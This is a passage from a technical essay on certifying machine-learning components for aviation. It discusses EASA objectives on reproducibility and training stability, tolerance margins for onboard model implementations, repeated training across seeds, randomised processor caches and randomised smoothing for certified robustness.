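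Hardware can also make a frozen model's output vary. EASA warns that graphics processors may have "non-deterministic pipelining", meaning that the timing or order of operations inside the chip can vary, and that existing hardware guidance doesn't cover this. A developer who uses such a processor in flight has to show that repeated runs agree, or at least stay within the tolerance.

### Computing the same function

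In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, propose a way to meet these objectives. They start from the model description and distinguish four levels of detail.

The lowest level, SL0, describes the model in pure mathematics. SL1 adds the number format and specifies what happens when a result does not fit, as when 1 is added to 127 in a signed 8-bit integer. SL2 fixes the order of every operation, because rounding can make the result depend on it. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. SL3 specifies how the processor carries out each step, including when it rounds. If the trained and onboard models match at SL3, their outputs agree bit for bit.

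Valot and colleagues regard exact agreement as too strict for most projects. Engineers might have to reverse-engineer the training software and imitate its calculations, and their work would apply to only one version of that software. The team uses ONNX, a widely supported open format for describing networks, but it leaves out some details of its operations and does not define what happens when a number is too large for its number format. ONNX therefore does not meet even SL1.

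They therefore look for a tolerance that is small enough to preserve the properties already verified. Let f be the true answer, f₁ the trained model and f₂ the onboard model. M is a measure of error, R is the largest acceptable value of M, and g is a safety budget. The engineers look for a margin ε such that:

if M(f, f₁) ≤ R − g, and |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ ε for every tested input x, then M(f, f₂) ≤ R.

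For the largest error, this follows from the triangle inequality: |f(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|. Rebuilding the model can increase the error by at most ε, so a budget of g = ε is enough. The same holds for the mean absolute error. One of the team's models had a mean absolute error of 0.053 and a limit of 0.07, which left a margin of 0.017. The engineers repeat the calculation for each measure and use the smallest margin.

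This also lets two groups divide the work. One checks the trained model against the true answers. The other checks that the onboard model stays within ε of the trained one, which requires neither the true answers nor knowledge of the training. The calculation does not depend on the seed.

The team tested two small networks for helicopters. The first estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 quantities measured over 16 time steps, and the second calculates loads on the aircraft. For the second, the engineers used two open-source tools, ACETONE and onnx2c, to generate C code from a description of the network, and ran the code on the NXP T1042, an embedded processor. Engineers can review and compile this code under DO-178C like other source code. Neither tool supports the type of layer in the weight estimator, so the engineers rebuilt that model by hand in SCADE, a commercial design tool that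 also generates C.

The team also tried less precise number formats on an Intel server, since these can save memory and time. Its results give the largest difference from the trained model on 4,288 test samples for the weight estimator and 2,000 for the loads model:

| Version | Weight estimator (margin 0.008) | Loads model (margin 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| C code on the T1042, 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
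| 16-bit floating point | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

The code from ACETONE and the code from onnx2c had the same largest error, more than 20,000 times smaller than the margin. This is strong evidence that moving a network to an embedded processor need not change it in any way that matters. Some of the other verdicts are less certain. The loads model is reported to fail in two formats with a printed error of 0.01, which is below its margin of 0.015, so either the errors are printed with too few digits or the verdicts are wrong.

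The formula behind the smallest margins, which come from R², the share of the variation in the true answers that a model explains, also has a weakness. It limits the growth in squared error using the trained model's bias, which is its average error after positive and negative errors cancel out. Suppose a model is wrong by +0.1 on one input and −0.1 on another, so that its bias is zero. If rounding makes these errors +0.11 and −0.11, the mean squared error rises by 0.0021, but with ε = 0.01 the formula allows for a rise of only 0.0001. The formula is safe if the rounding errors are unrelated to the model's own errors, which is plausible, but the engineers would have to show it. Without this assumption, the weight estimator's margin falls from 0.008 to about 0.003. The C code still passes easily, but the 16-bit floating-point version becomes a borderline case.

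Valot and colleagues measured the differences only on test samples, and they leave a sound proof that ε holds for every input to future work. They suggest that developers might instead bound the probability of exceeding ε. They also question whether EASA's test data set is enough to verify an implementation, since it was designed to measure accuracy, not to find the inputs where rounding does the most harm.

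Classifiers need extra care because they output the class with the highest score, so a tiny rounding difference can change the answer when two scores are almost equal. The team proposes to try several values of ε and calculate how far accuracy could fall at each. That protects overall accuracy, but the onboard model may still disagree with the trained one on a few images.

### The retrained successor

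The main objection to certifying only the frozen model is that models rarely stay frozen for the life of an aircraft. Developers collect new photographs, replace a camera or correct a fault, and then retrain the model. Tests of the old network don't directly measure how the new one behaves, because changing only the seed can change the mistakes a network makes. In a project on certifying machine learning, the research consortium AVSI raised the related question of how much retraining is necessary after changes to the sensors or the network's structure.

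The FAA replies that "each new version is subjected to safety assurance". On this view the successor is a new component, which the authority approves on separate evidence. The same applies if the developer keeps the weights but changes the onboard computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that under EASA's approach the applicant must then analyse which objectives to reassess, because the earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over.

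This answers the safety objection, since no untested network reaches an aircraft. But, as the FAA acknowledges, having to assure each update limits how often a developer can issue one. Some of the work is easy to repeat, since engineers can keep the requirements and the code generator, and compare the new onboard model with the new trained model automatically. Flight tests and freshly labelled images cost much more. Developers need some fresh images because a test set stops being an independent check if they keep choosing networks by their results on it.

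Companies want a cheaper way to certify updated models. Evans reports that Jean-Guillaume Durand of the aircraft maker Joby Aviation sees a "sweet spot" between static and self-learning systems, where developers could update trained models periodically without full recertification. Durand called safe updating the next big question. This approach would have to rely partly on evidence from earlier versions, which is relevant only if the training process reliably produces networks of similar quality. A developer can certify a single frozen model without showing that the process is reliable, but one good result does not justify testing later versions less.

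## The case for requiring similar results across many seeds

A developer can show that a training process is reliable by running it with many different seeds and checking that every network it produces is acceptable. If training works with seed 42 but fails with seed 43, engineers who favour this approach see a warning, even if anyone can reproduce the successful run bit for bit.

*Learning to be Reproducible* (Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) explains that fixing the seed does not address this concern, because training remains as sensitive to the random draws as before. A developer who uses only one seed never learns how sensitive it is.

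### Three objectives in EASA's concept paper

The main official support for this view is in three objectives of EASA's 2024 concept paper. Under LM-07-SL, which applies to supervised learning, the applicant should consider the trade-off between bias and variance when choosing a family of models and provide "evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process". Under LM-08, the applicant should ensure that the bias and variance of the selected model meet requirements set before training. Under LM-11, the applicant should carry out "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms". EASA names random initialisation, the random choice of starting weights, as one possible source of instability.

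Bias is the error that remains when the predictions of many training runs are averaged. Variance measures how widely the individual runs scatter around that average. For a photograph x with true value y, let f(x) be the prediction from one run and f̄(x) the average prediction over many runs. Then:

average of (f(x) − y)² = (f̄(x) − y)² + average of (f(x) − f̄(x))²

The right-hand side is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose a developer trains two families of networks five times each, and every network estimates the position of a runway edge that is really at pixel 100:

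| | Five estimates | Average | Mean absolute error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 104, 104, 103, 105, 104 | 104 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Family B | 100, 94, 106, 96, 104 | 100 | 4 | 20.8 |

Both families have a mean error of 4 pixels. If the requirement is at most 5 pixels, every run of family A meets it, but two of the five runs of family B do not. A developer who trained family B once and happened to get the first network would have no evidence of this.

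EASA's anticipated means of compliance, its suggestions for meeting each objective, make clear that reproducibility in LM-07-SL means statistical repeatability. EASA recommends choosing a family complex enough to keep bias low, but not so complex that its variance is high, "in order to ensure reproducibility". Family A is reproducible in this sense even if no two of its runs produce the same weights, but family B is not, even if the developer can repeat each run bit for bit.

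EASA also suggests that simpler models usually have lower variance, and accepts a simpler model with somewhat more bias if it still meets its performance targets. For complex models such as neural networks, it recommends regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. However, a smaller network can vary more between seeds than a larger one. When Ahmed and colleagues trained networks to sort images into 100 classes, the accuracy of ShuffleNet-V2, a lightweight design, had a standard deviation of 0.30 percentage points between seeds, compared with 0.17 for VGG-16, a much larger network. An applicant therefore has to measure the spread rather than infer it from the size of the network.

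### Measuring the spread

EASA suggests estimating bias and variance by holding back some data or by resampling, which means training repeatedly on altered versions of the same data set. In k-fold sampling, the developer divides the data into k parts and trains k times, each time leaving out a different part and testing on it. In bootstrapping, the developer draws photographs at random to make a new data set of the original size, putting each one back after drawing it, so some photographs appear several times and about 37% do not appear. The jackknife leaves out one photograph at a time, which would take over 200,000 training runs for a collection the size of Daedalean's.

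Resampling can badly underestimate the spread if the photographs resemble one another. Random folds would have the same weakness as Daedalean's random validation set, which contained near-duplicates of training photographs. A developer should therefore leave out whole runways instead of individual photographs.

These methods vary the data, and EASA does not say whether the seed should change too. If the seed stays fixed, the measured variance shows only how the results depend on the data. If both change, the developer can't separate their effects. One solution is to make five resampled data sets and train on each with five seeds. The variation among networks trained on the same data set comes from the seed. The variation between the five data sets' average results comes mostly from the data, although it still includes a fifth of the seed's variance.

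Daedalean's design uses the average of four networks in flight. If the effects of the starting weights are independent, averaging divides the variance they cause by four, but it does not reduce the variance that comes from the shared training photographs. A developer using such a design should therefore measure the spread between averages, since individual networks may vary more than the requirement allows while their averages stay well within it.

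The suggested measurement for LM-08 is less satisfactory. EASA proposes to measure bias as the mean of the "in sample error", the error on the training data, and variance as the statistical variance of that error. It does not say whether this variance is taken over photographs or over training runs. If it is taken over photographs, a developer can calculate it from a single network, and it gives no information about other seeds. Variance over training runs is closer to the usual meaning but can still mislead, because a network that memorises its training photographs has almost no error on them whatever the seed. Such a network would score well on both measures and might still be erratic on new runways. LM-07-SL avoids this problem by using validation data, and an applicant would do well to use it for LM-08 too.

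### Stability of the learning algorithm

LM-11 covers the stability of the training algorithm, meaning that slightly different training conditions give networks that behave in nearly the same way. A separate objective, LM-12, covers the trained model's stability under small changes to its input. An algorithm could be stable in the first sense and still reliably produce networks that overreact to sensor noise.

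The idea goes back to EASA's joint projects with Daedalean on Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). According to *CoDANN II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020. It examined how well networks generalise to new data and produced the W-shaped development process that EASA later adopted. For LM-11, EASA cites the first report's section on disturbances to the training data, such as replaced items, added noise and labelling errors, and adds that applicants "may" also consider random initialisation, optimisation methods and the tuning of settings.

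Stability under changes to the data matters for safety because it limits how much worse a network performs on new photographs than on its training photographs. Suppose that replacing any one training photograph, with the random draws held the same, changes the network's error on any given picture by at most β. Then the average error on new photographs exceeds the average error on the training photographs by at most β, on average over the possible training sets. This is because a training photograph differs from a new one only in that the network has trained on it, and swapping the two changes the error by at most β.

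This argument holds the random draws fixed, so it gives no assurance about what happens when the seed changes. Replacing a photograph might barely change the trained network under seed 42 or seed 43, yet the two seeds could produce very different networks. Data stability and seed stability therefore need separate evidence. Because EASA only invites applicants to consider random initialisation, an applicant could follow its suggestions for all three objectives without changing the seed. Requiring training to succeed across many seeds is a natural extension of EASA's position, but EASA has not explicitly stated this requirement.

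EASA also has not said how large the spread may be. Under LM-02, the applicant defines the acceptable levels of bias, variance and stability, which EASA notes generally depend on the use. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center similarly observe that EASA's guidance as a whole sets objectives but does not specify the tools and processes for meeting them.

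EASA commissioned research to fill some of these gaps. *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, summarises a two-year project on data quality, generalisation and robustness, completed in 2024. It reports that some theoretical measures of generalisation correlate negatively with how well models generalise, which is a good reason to prefer measured results to theoretical bounds. The project's work on stability examined whether a trained model keeps its performance when the input is noisy or corrupted. LM-12 covers that question, so the work helps applicants less with LM-11.

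### From guidance to proposed rules

In November 2025, EASA began turning its guidance into regulation with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the notice was the first part of a two-stage proposal, and the public had three months to comment.

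In its summary of the proposal, EASA explains the purpose but not what will happen to LM-07-SL, LM-08 and LM-11. This could matter a good deal to applicants. The concept paper offers suggestions that they can discuss with the agency, whereas a detailed specification would have more formal standing and would need to define loose phrases such as "evidence of the reproducibility" more clearly.

EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic), and advanced automation where the human user may not be present. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

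In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed both documents among its recent work but did not list a second regulatory proposal. The paper includes questions that authorities might ask an applicant, such as how the applicant selected the data and verified that the model generalises, but none is about repeated training. EASA does state in the paper that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

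### Training the network 25 times

The simplest way to gather evidence is to repeat the whole training run and report every result. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gundersen and others, which recommends at least 25 runs to support statistically sound conclusions. (Odd Erik Gundersen is also an author of the 2026 paper, which used 20 seeds.)

That figure comes from research on whether one method is better than another on average. For certification, the bad runs matter more. Even if 25 networks in a row were acceptable, up to about 11% of seeds could still produce an unacceptable one, at 95% confidence. The number of runs should therefore depend on the claim the developer wants to make.

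The time needed for repeated training also varies widely. Ahmed and colleagues trained small image classifiers 280 times, and ran some searches for good settings, in about 230 hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, 25 runs take less than a day. The largest classifier in the Huawei study took about 7 hours to train, so 25 runs would take a little over a week on one machine, or a day on several. A developer of a large language model could not afford 25 complete runs, but the networks now proposed for aircraft are far smaller.

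The developer has to decide what counts as a pass before starting. Similarity alone is a poor criterion because it would penalise a process for producing an unusually good network and could approve one that produced 25 equally bad ones. A better criterion limits both the error of each network and the spread between them. For the runway network, every run might have to place the threshold within a set number of pixels on unseen runways, and the variation between runs might have to be small enough for later versions to be predictable. The developer should also report failed runs, because if a process needs 40 attempts to produce 25 acceptable networks, the 15 failures are the most important evidence about it.

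### A loss function that reduces variation

Instead of only measuring the spread, Ahmed and colleagues try to reduce it by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For a classifier this is normally the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct class. They add two penalties:

L = CE + λ_s |CE − CE_prev| + λ_v V

Here CE is the cross-entropy and CE_prev is its value in the previous epoch, so the first penalty discourages sudden changes. V measures how much the network's raw scores vary between images of the same class in a batch. The constants λ_s and λ_v set the strength of the penalties.

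The gradient of the first penalty, which determines how training corrects the weights, always points along the gradient of the cross-entropy or directly against it. The penalty therefore multiplies the ordinary correction by 1 + λ_s when the loss is higher than in the previous epoch, and by 1 − λ_s when it is lower. The second penalty pulls the scores for each class closer together. Neither penalty compares networks trained with different seeds, so they could reduce the spread between seeds only indirectly, and only experiments can confirm whether they do.

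The researchers trained three image classifiers with 20 seeds each, after switching off sources of implementation nondeterminism. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each cell gives the result with the ordinary loss and then with the new one:

| Data and network | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
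| CIFAR-10, ResNet-14 | 88.2 → 88.3 | 0.14 → 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.8 → 93.7 | 0.12 → 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ShuffleNet-V2 | 90.8 → 90.7 | 0.20 → 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-14 | 62.6 → 62.1 | 0.16 → 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 74.0 → 74.2 | 0.17 → 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNet-V2 | 67.9 → 67.8 | 0.30 → 0.07 |

The spread fell in all six cases, especially for ShuffleNet-V2 on CIFAR-100. The small reductions for VGG-16 could be due to chance, since a standard deviation estimated from 20 runs is uncertain by about 16%.

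The penalties did not always reduce the spread. With ResNet-32, a deeper network that tended to overfit CIFAR-100, the spread grew from 0.21 to 0.25 points in groups of 15 runs. In tests on three models that forecast the temperature of electricity transformers, the spread mostly fell, but for the iTransformer model it rose by 20% and 4% at the two shorter forecasting ranges and fell by 9% at the longest.

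The reported reductions are probably too favourable, because the published procedure scores each penalty setting by test accuracy across several seeds, and neither image collection had a separate validation set. The team also tuned the penalties separately for each network and data set. In another comparison of ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10, using groups of 15 runs, the standard deviation fell by only about 9%, from 0.207 to 0.189, compared with the 42% reported for the main experiment.

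A smaller spread can also come with lower accuracy. For ResNet-14 on CIFAR-100, a run two standard deviations below average would reach about 62.3% accuracy with the ordinary loss but only 61.9% with the new one, because the smaller spread did not make up for the drop in average accuracy. Reducing the spread in one measure does not guarantee a smaller spread in another. For ShuffleNet-V2 on CIFAR-100, the spread in accuracy fell by 77% while the spread in cross-entropy rose slightly, from 0.017 to 0.020. Cross-entropy depends on the network's confidence, so its spread would matter for a component that reports its own uncertainty.

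The method is promising for processes that are unusually sensitive to the seed, but it can't replace repeated training, because a developer would have to train with many seeds to show that it worked. It might also be unsuitable for Daedalean's system, because penalties that made the four networks more alike could make their disagreement less useful as a warning.

### The networks that will never fly

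Supporters of the frozen-model view object that only one network will be installed in the aircraft. If that network is safe, they argue, it doesn't matter that 24 others trained with different seeds would have been worse. They are right that the other networks don't affect how the installed one behaves, and EASA's statement that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its learning process is too strong if read literally.

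It is easier to defend as a statement about evidence. When there are too few tests to settle the question, a clean result is stronger evidence if the process behind it rarely goes wrong, and the 25 runs are a way to estimate how often it does.

Comparing networks trained with different seeds can also point to weaknesses in the network that will fly, because it gives a list of doubtful cases that a single network cannot. If 25 networks trained on the same photographs disagree about a picture of a runway at dusk, the photographs did not fully determine the answer, and the installed network's answer depends partly on its seed. The developer can then collect more pictures of that kind, label them carefully and test the installed network on them.

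Developers who train many networks may be tempted to pick the one with the best test score. Suppose that 25 networks all have a true error rate of 2%, and the developer tests each on 1,000 images. If their mistakes are independent, the best network will probably make only about 12, an apparent error rate of 1.2%. A developer who chose it on that basis would be picking the luckiest network and overstating its performance. Cima and colleagues warn that anyone who evaluates several models on the test set must control the process carefully, or the guarantees about new data may no longer hold. One remedy is to choose the network using validation data and keep the test set for the chosen network. A stricter one is to name the flight seed, the seed whose network will be installed, before training begins. Because that network isn't selected for its results, the results of the other 24 are direct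 evidence of what to expect from it.

The objection is strongest when testing alone is sufficient. Engineers can check the Collins cruise-altitude network against an existing algorithm, so training more networks from other seeds would add little. The objection is much weaker for a vision system with few labelled photographs. It is weaker still if the developer plans to retrain every year and wants the authority to accept less testing each time, because the networks trained from other seeds are the best available evidence of how the retrained ones will behave.

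Even then, training with many seeds is no better than an exact rerun at exposing wrong labels. All five networks in family A place the runway edge 3 to 5 pixels too far to the same side. If the annotators caused that error, only a test set with independently checked labels would reveal it.

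## The case for allowing randomness in service with a bounded failure probability

Even if a developer tries many seeds, the network installed in the aircraft is still frozen and deterministic. Supporters of the most permissive position would drop this requirement too. They would let a component draw random numbers in flight, so that two runs on the same photograph could give different answers, as long as the developer shows that a dangerous answer is improbable enough.

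Aviation already tolerates failures whose timing nobody can predict, such as those of a pump or a memory chip. Engineers estimate the failure rate and add duplicates until the whole system meets its target. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives the usual target for a function as critical as flight control as a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### How far the comparison with hardware goes

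Duplicates help because separate pieces of hardware mostly wear out independently. Running a network twice may help much less. Suppose that three networks are each wrong 1% of the time on average:

| Network | How its errors arise | Chance that two runs on one input are both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | Every input has a 1% chance of a wrong answer | 0.01% |
| B | 2% of inputs have a 50% chance, the rest have none | 0.5% |
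| C | 1% of inputs always get a wrong answer, the rest never do | 1% |

Network C is an ordinary frozen network, so a second run adds nothing. Network A behaves like hardware. A real network that draws random numbers is likely to resemble B, because fog or glare makes some images hard whatever numbers it draws. A developer who wants credit for repeated runs therefore has to measure how the errors cluster, because the average error rate does not show this.

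The ED-324 committee's view that a model is either correct or incorrect suits network C but not A or B, which on some inputs are right on one run and wrong on the next. Only a probability can describe whether A and B are correct on those inputs.

### Processors with randomised timing

Two EU-funded projects, PROARTIS and the later PROXIMA, deliberately added randomness to processors to make safety-critical software easier to justify.

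The problem was to bound the worst-case execution time of a control program, which must finish each calculation before a deadline. Caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data, make the bound hard to find. The program runs faster when its data are in the cache, and whether they are there depends on details such as the order of earlier accesses. According to *PROXIMA*, a paper on the second project, most industrial developers rely on measurement. But the longest time measured is a safe bound only if the tests happened to include the worst circumstances.

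Conventional caches make room by discarding the least recently used item. If a program loops over five items and the cache holds four, the discarded item is always the one the program uses next, so every access misses. With only four items in the loop, every access after the first pass would hit. A small change to the program can therefore move it from the best case to the worst, and tests of the old version would not reveal this.

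Rapita Systems' *PROXIMA Factsheet* describes the projects' alternative, a cache that discards an item at random. With this cache, the five-item loop misses on 40% of accesses on average. After any miss, the chance that the next 20 accesses all miss is 4⁻²⁰, or about one in a trillion. The worst case is still possible, but engineers can calculate how unlikely it is. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the thesis of PROARTIS is that probabilistic analysis can make the risk of such cases "quantifiably negligible".

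To apply the method, engineers run the complete program many times on the randomised processor, fit a probability distribution to its execution times, and read off the time that a run would exceed with some tiny probability. The slides *results from proartis fp7 project* give 10⁻¹⁶ as an example. PROXIMA applied the idea to multicore processors. Where it did not randomise a component, it could make the component run at its slowest during the measurements.

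The calculation requires the timings to be independent and to follow the same distribution. *PROARTIS* (Broster, 2012), a blog post for the project partner Rapita Systems, warned that using probabilities for worst-case timing "gets a bit tricky". On a conventional processor, successive runs share hidden conditions, and their timings follow an unknown distribution. The chance of five 1s in a row is 1 in 7,776 for a fair die, but it is unknown for the slides' example of a system that outputs 1, 4, 5, 2 and so on.

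The approach faces serious objections. A few thousand runs can't directly show anything about a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, so the result depends on the fitted curve holding far beyond the data. Random caches also don't address variation in the program's inputs, so the bound may be wrong if an unusual input sends the program down a slow path that the tests never took. Conventional caches are also sometimes easier to analyse by proof. For example, an analyst can guarantee that a four-item loop always hits after one pass. With random replacement, loading one item may evict another, so no fixed number of passes guarantees that all four are in the cache.

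Rapita Systems reports that the method worked on customised hardware, but acknowledges "significant commercial challenges" in persuading even safety-critical industries to adopt new hardware. PROXIMA therefore also looked at producing the randomness in software.

The projects' main idea is still useful for machine learning. Adding randomness can make a safety argument easier when it replaces unknown circumstances with draws from a distribution the engineers chose.

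### How randomised smoothing works

Randomised smoothing does this for image classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. It turns any classifier into a smoothed classifier, whose answer is the class that the original would most often give to noisy copies of the image. Nobody can calculate this class exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling:

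1. Make 100 copies of the image, add independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and classify the copies. The most common class is the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many the network puts in the candidate class.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate class. The procedure allows a probability α, normally 0.001, that the bound is too high.
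4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise abstain.

The smoothed classifier is guaranteed to give the same answer if the image changes by less than R. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where black is 0 and white is 1. A change of size 1 could turn one black pixel white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255 each.

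The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy images, one around the original and one around the altered version. If an attacker moves the image by δ, some of the noisy copies change class, but only so many can. Cohen and colleagues work out the least favourable classifier that is consistent with p, which separates the classes by a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even this classifier gives the altered image's noisy copies the original class with probability

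Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above one half whenever ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument uses nothing about the network's structure, so it works for networks of any size. It even holds if the original classifier is itself random.

If the true probability is p, all 100,000 copies agree with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.001 gives p = 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and a radius of about 3.8σ, the largest that this sample size can certify. If 99,000 copies agree, the radius is about 2.3σ, and if 70,000 agree, it is about 0.5σ. Even if every copy agreed, certifying a radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 samples, and 5σ about 24 million.

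A higher noise level gives larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 49% of the test images correctly with at least that radius, and 67% correctly when no radius was required. The best classifier for a radius of 3.0 scored 12% and 44%.

A smoothed classifier is more repeatable than its use of random numbers suggests, because its answer is a vote. If each noisy copy has a 60% chance of getting the winning class and the rest all go to one rival, a vote of 1,000 copies fails to pick the winner about once in 10 billion attempts. Close votes are less stable, and the method abstains on many of them. A component in service doesn't need the full 100,000 copies if it only has to give an answer. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds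 per image and abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies.

### What the guarantee omits

The certificate shows that the answer is stable, but not that it is right. If the network consistently mistakes a taxiway for a runway, the vote may be unanimous and the radius large.

It also covers only changes that are small by one particular measure. With σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of about 1.9. Darkening every pixel of a 128 by 128 greyscale image by 4 levels out of 255 is a change of size 2.0, which is outside that radius, and a cloud's shadow can darken an image far more. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a broad family of noise distributions, the certifiable radius shrinks as images gain pixels if size depends mainly on the largest changes. If size is the largest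 change to any single pixel, the radius falls in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. Larger images can tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out, which offsets some of this loss.

Attackers are not limited to small changes either, and *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security.

If an inspector objects that α = 0.001 is far too high for aviation, the developer can make it much smaller with only a small loss of certified radius. At α = 0.001, a component that certified one image per second could issue 3.6 false certificates an hour and still keep within the allowance. To keep the chance of any false certificate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the developer would need α to be about 3 × 10⁻¹³. With a unanimous vote of 100,000, that reduces the radius only from 3.8σ to 3.4σ. At such small probabilities, the argument also depends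 on the quality of the random number generator and on an attacker being unable to predict it.

The larger risk comes from ordinary mistakes. A classifier with 67% accuracy is wrong, or abstains, on about a third of unaltered images, and tightening α does not reduce that share.

An attacker can make the classifier abstain repeatedly by altering images so that the vote is nearly tied. The developer also has to decide what the aircraft does when the component gives no answer, and show that this response is safe.

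### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Computing time is still the main practical obstacle. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed the standard method with 100,000 samples. Certifying one ImageNet picture took about two minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. Certifying one tiny CIFAR-10 picture with a compact network took over 11 minutes on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.

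Their alternative cut the second figure to 1.4 seconds. It runs the network once instead of classifying noisy copies, and calculates how the noise would affect the class scores by treating the network as approximately linear near the image. It then samples from a simple distribution fitted to the result.

The fast method's reported accuracy is a reason to doubt its guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the standard method gave a correct, certified answer for only 8.4% of images when the network had not been trained on noisy images, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The reported figure for the fast method, on networks trained the same way, was 85.4%. Both figures are meant to describe how the network classifies noisy copies, and the standard method measured this directly, so the fast method's approximation appears to miss most of the damage the noise does. Cohen and colleagues'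 theorem requires a valid lower bound on the network's own vote, and a confidence bound on samples from the fitted distribution does not provide one. An authority should not accept the two kinds of certificate as equivalent.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, are more explicit about what they give up. They replace the certificate with a faster test, tuned on representative images so that it rarely approves an answer that an attacker has changed. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, standard smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 runs of the network. The faster test approved 56% with 51 runs, 50 of which were used to choose the class. When they used the full certificate for images that the faster test rejected, the share approved or certified rose to 72%, but the average number of runs rose to 829.

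Their guarantee covers the average over future images, not any particular image. They set the limit on false approvals at 5%, but all of those false approvals could involve one kind of runway. The tuning formula also adds 1/(n + 1) to the error rate observed on n images, so a limit of one in a million would require about a million representative images. *RRISE* (2026) replaces thousands of noisy runs with one run of a second network, trained to predict the outcome of the vote across those runs.

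Other researchers are extending smoothing beyond classification. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) concerns systems that forecast where road users will go, and *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) concerns predictors whose output is itself random.

Smoothing also has deterministic alternatives. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, so a single run gives a certificate with no risk of sampling error. The largest, with two billion parameters, gave correct and certified answers for 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, whereas Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had reached 37% in 2019. At a radius of 0.14 the network reached 41%, compared with 56% for the smoothing baseline of Zargarbashi and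 colleagues. Randomness in service therefore still gives better results on large images, but it needs many more runs and leaves a small chance that a certificate is false.

### Testing for the failure rate

To find the failure rate in service, a developer has to test the component on a sample of the inputs it will receive, because a certificate for one image does not give that rate.

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that such tests should be the core of any approval. They wrote the paper in response to a draft of the EU's AI Act. Doms works for the inspection company TÜV Austria. Under their proposal, the developer must describe the conditions of use so precisely that an independent engineer could collect random samples from them. A risk analysis must set the minimum performance, and testers must check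 that the system meets this minimum on independent random samples that cannot have influenced the design or the training.

For the runway network, the description might specify the types of airport, the camera, the range of weather and light, and the procedure for choosing an approach at random. A fixed official set of test photographs would be unsuitable, because once developers know the pictures, or even what kind of pictures they are, that knowledge may influence the training. Nessler and colleagues also reject rules about what the training data contains, because only a test of the finished model shows what it learned.

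This kind of test works as well for a component that draws random numbers. The tester runs the component once on each sample, with fresh random draws as in service, and counts the unacceptable answers. The resulting failure rate reflects both the variation in inputs and the component's own randomness. An authority that accepts this evidence for a frozen network with a 1% error rate has no statistical reason to refuse it for a randomised one. It may still have practical reasons, since engineers can't investigate a random failure by repeating the input unless they recorded the generator's state.

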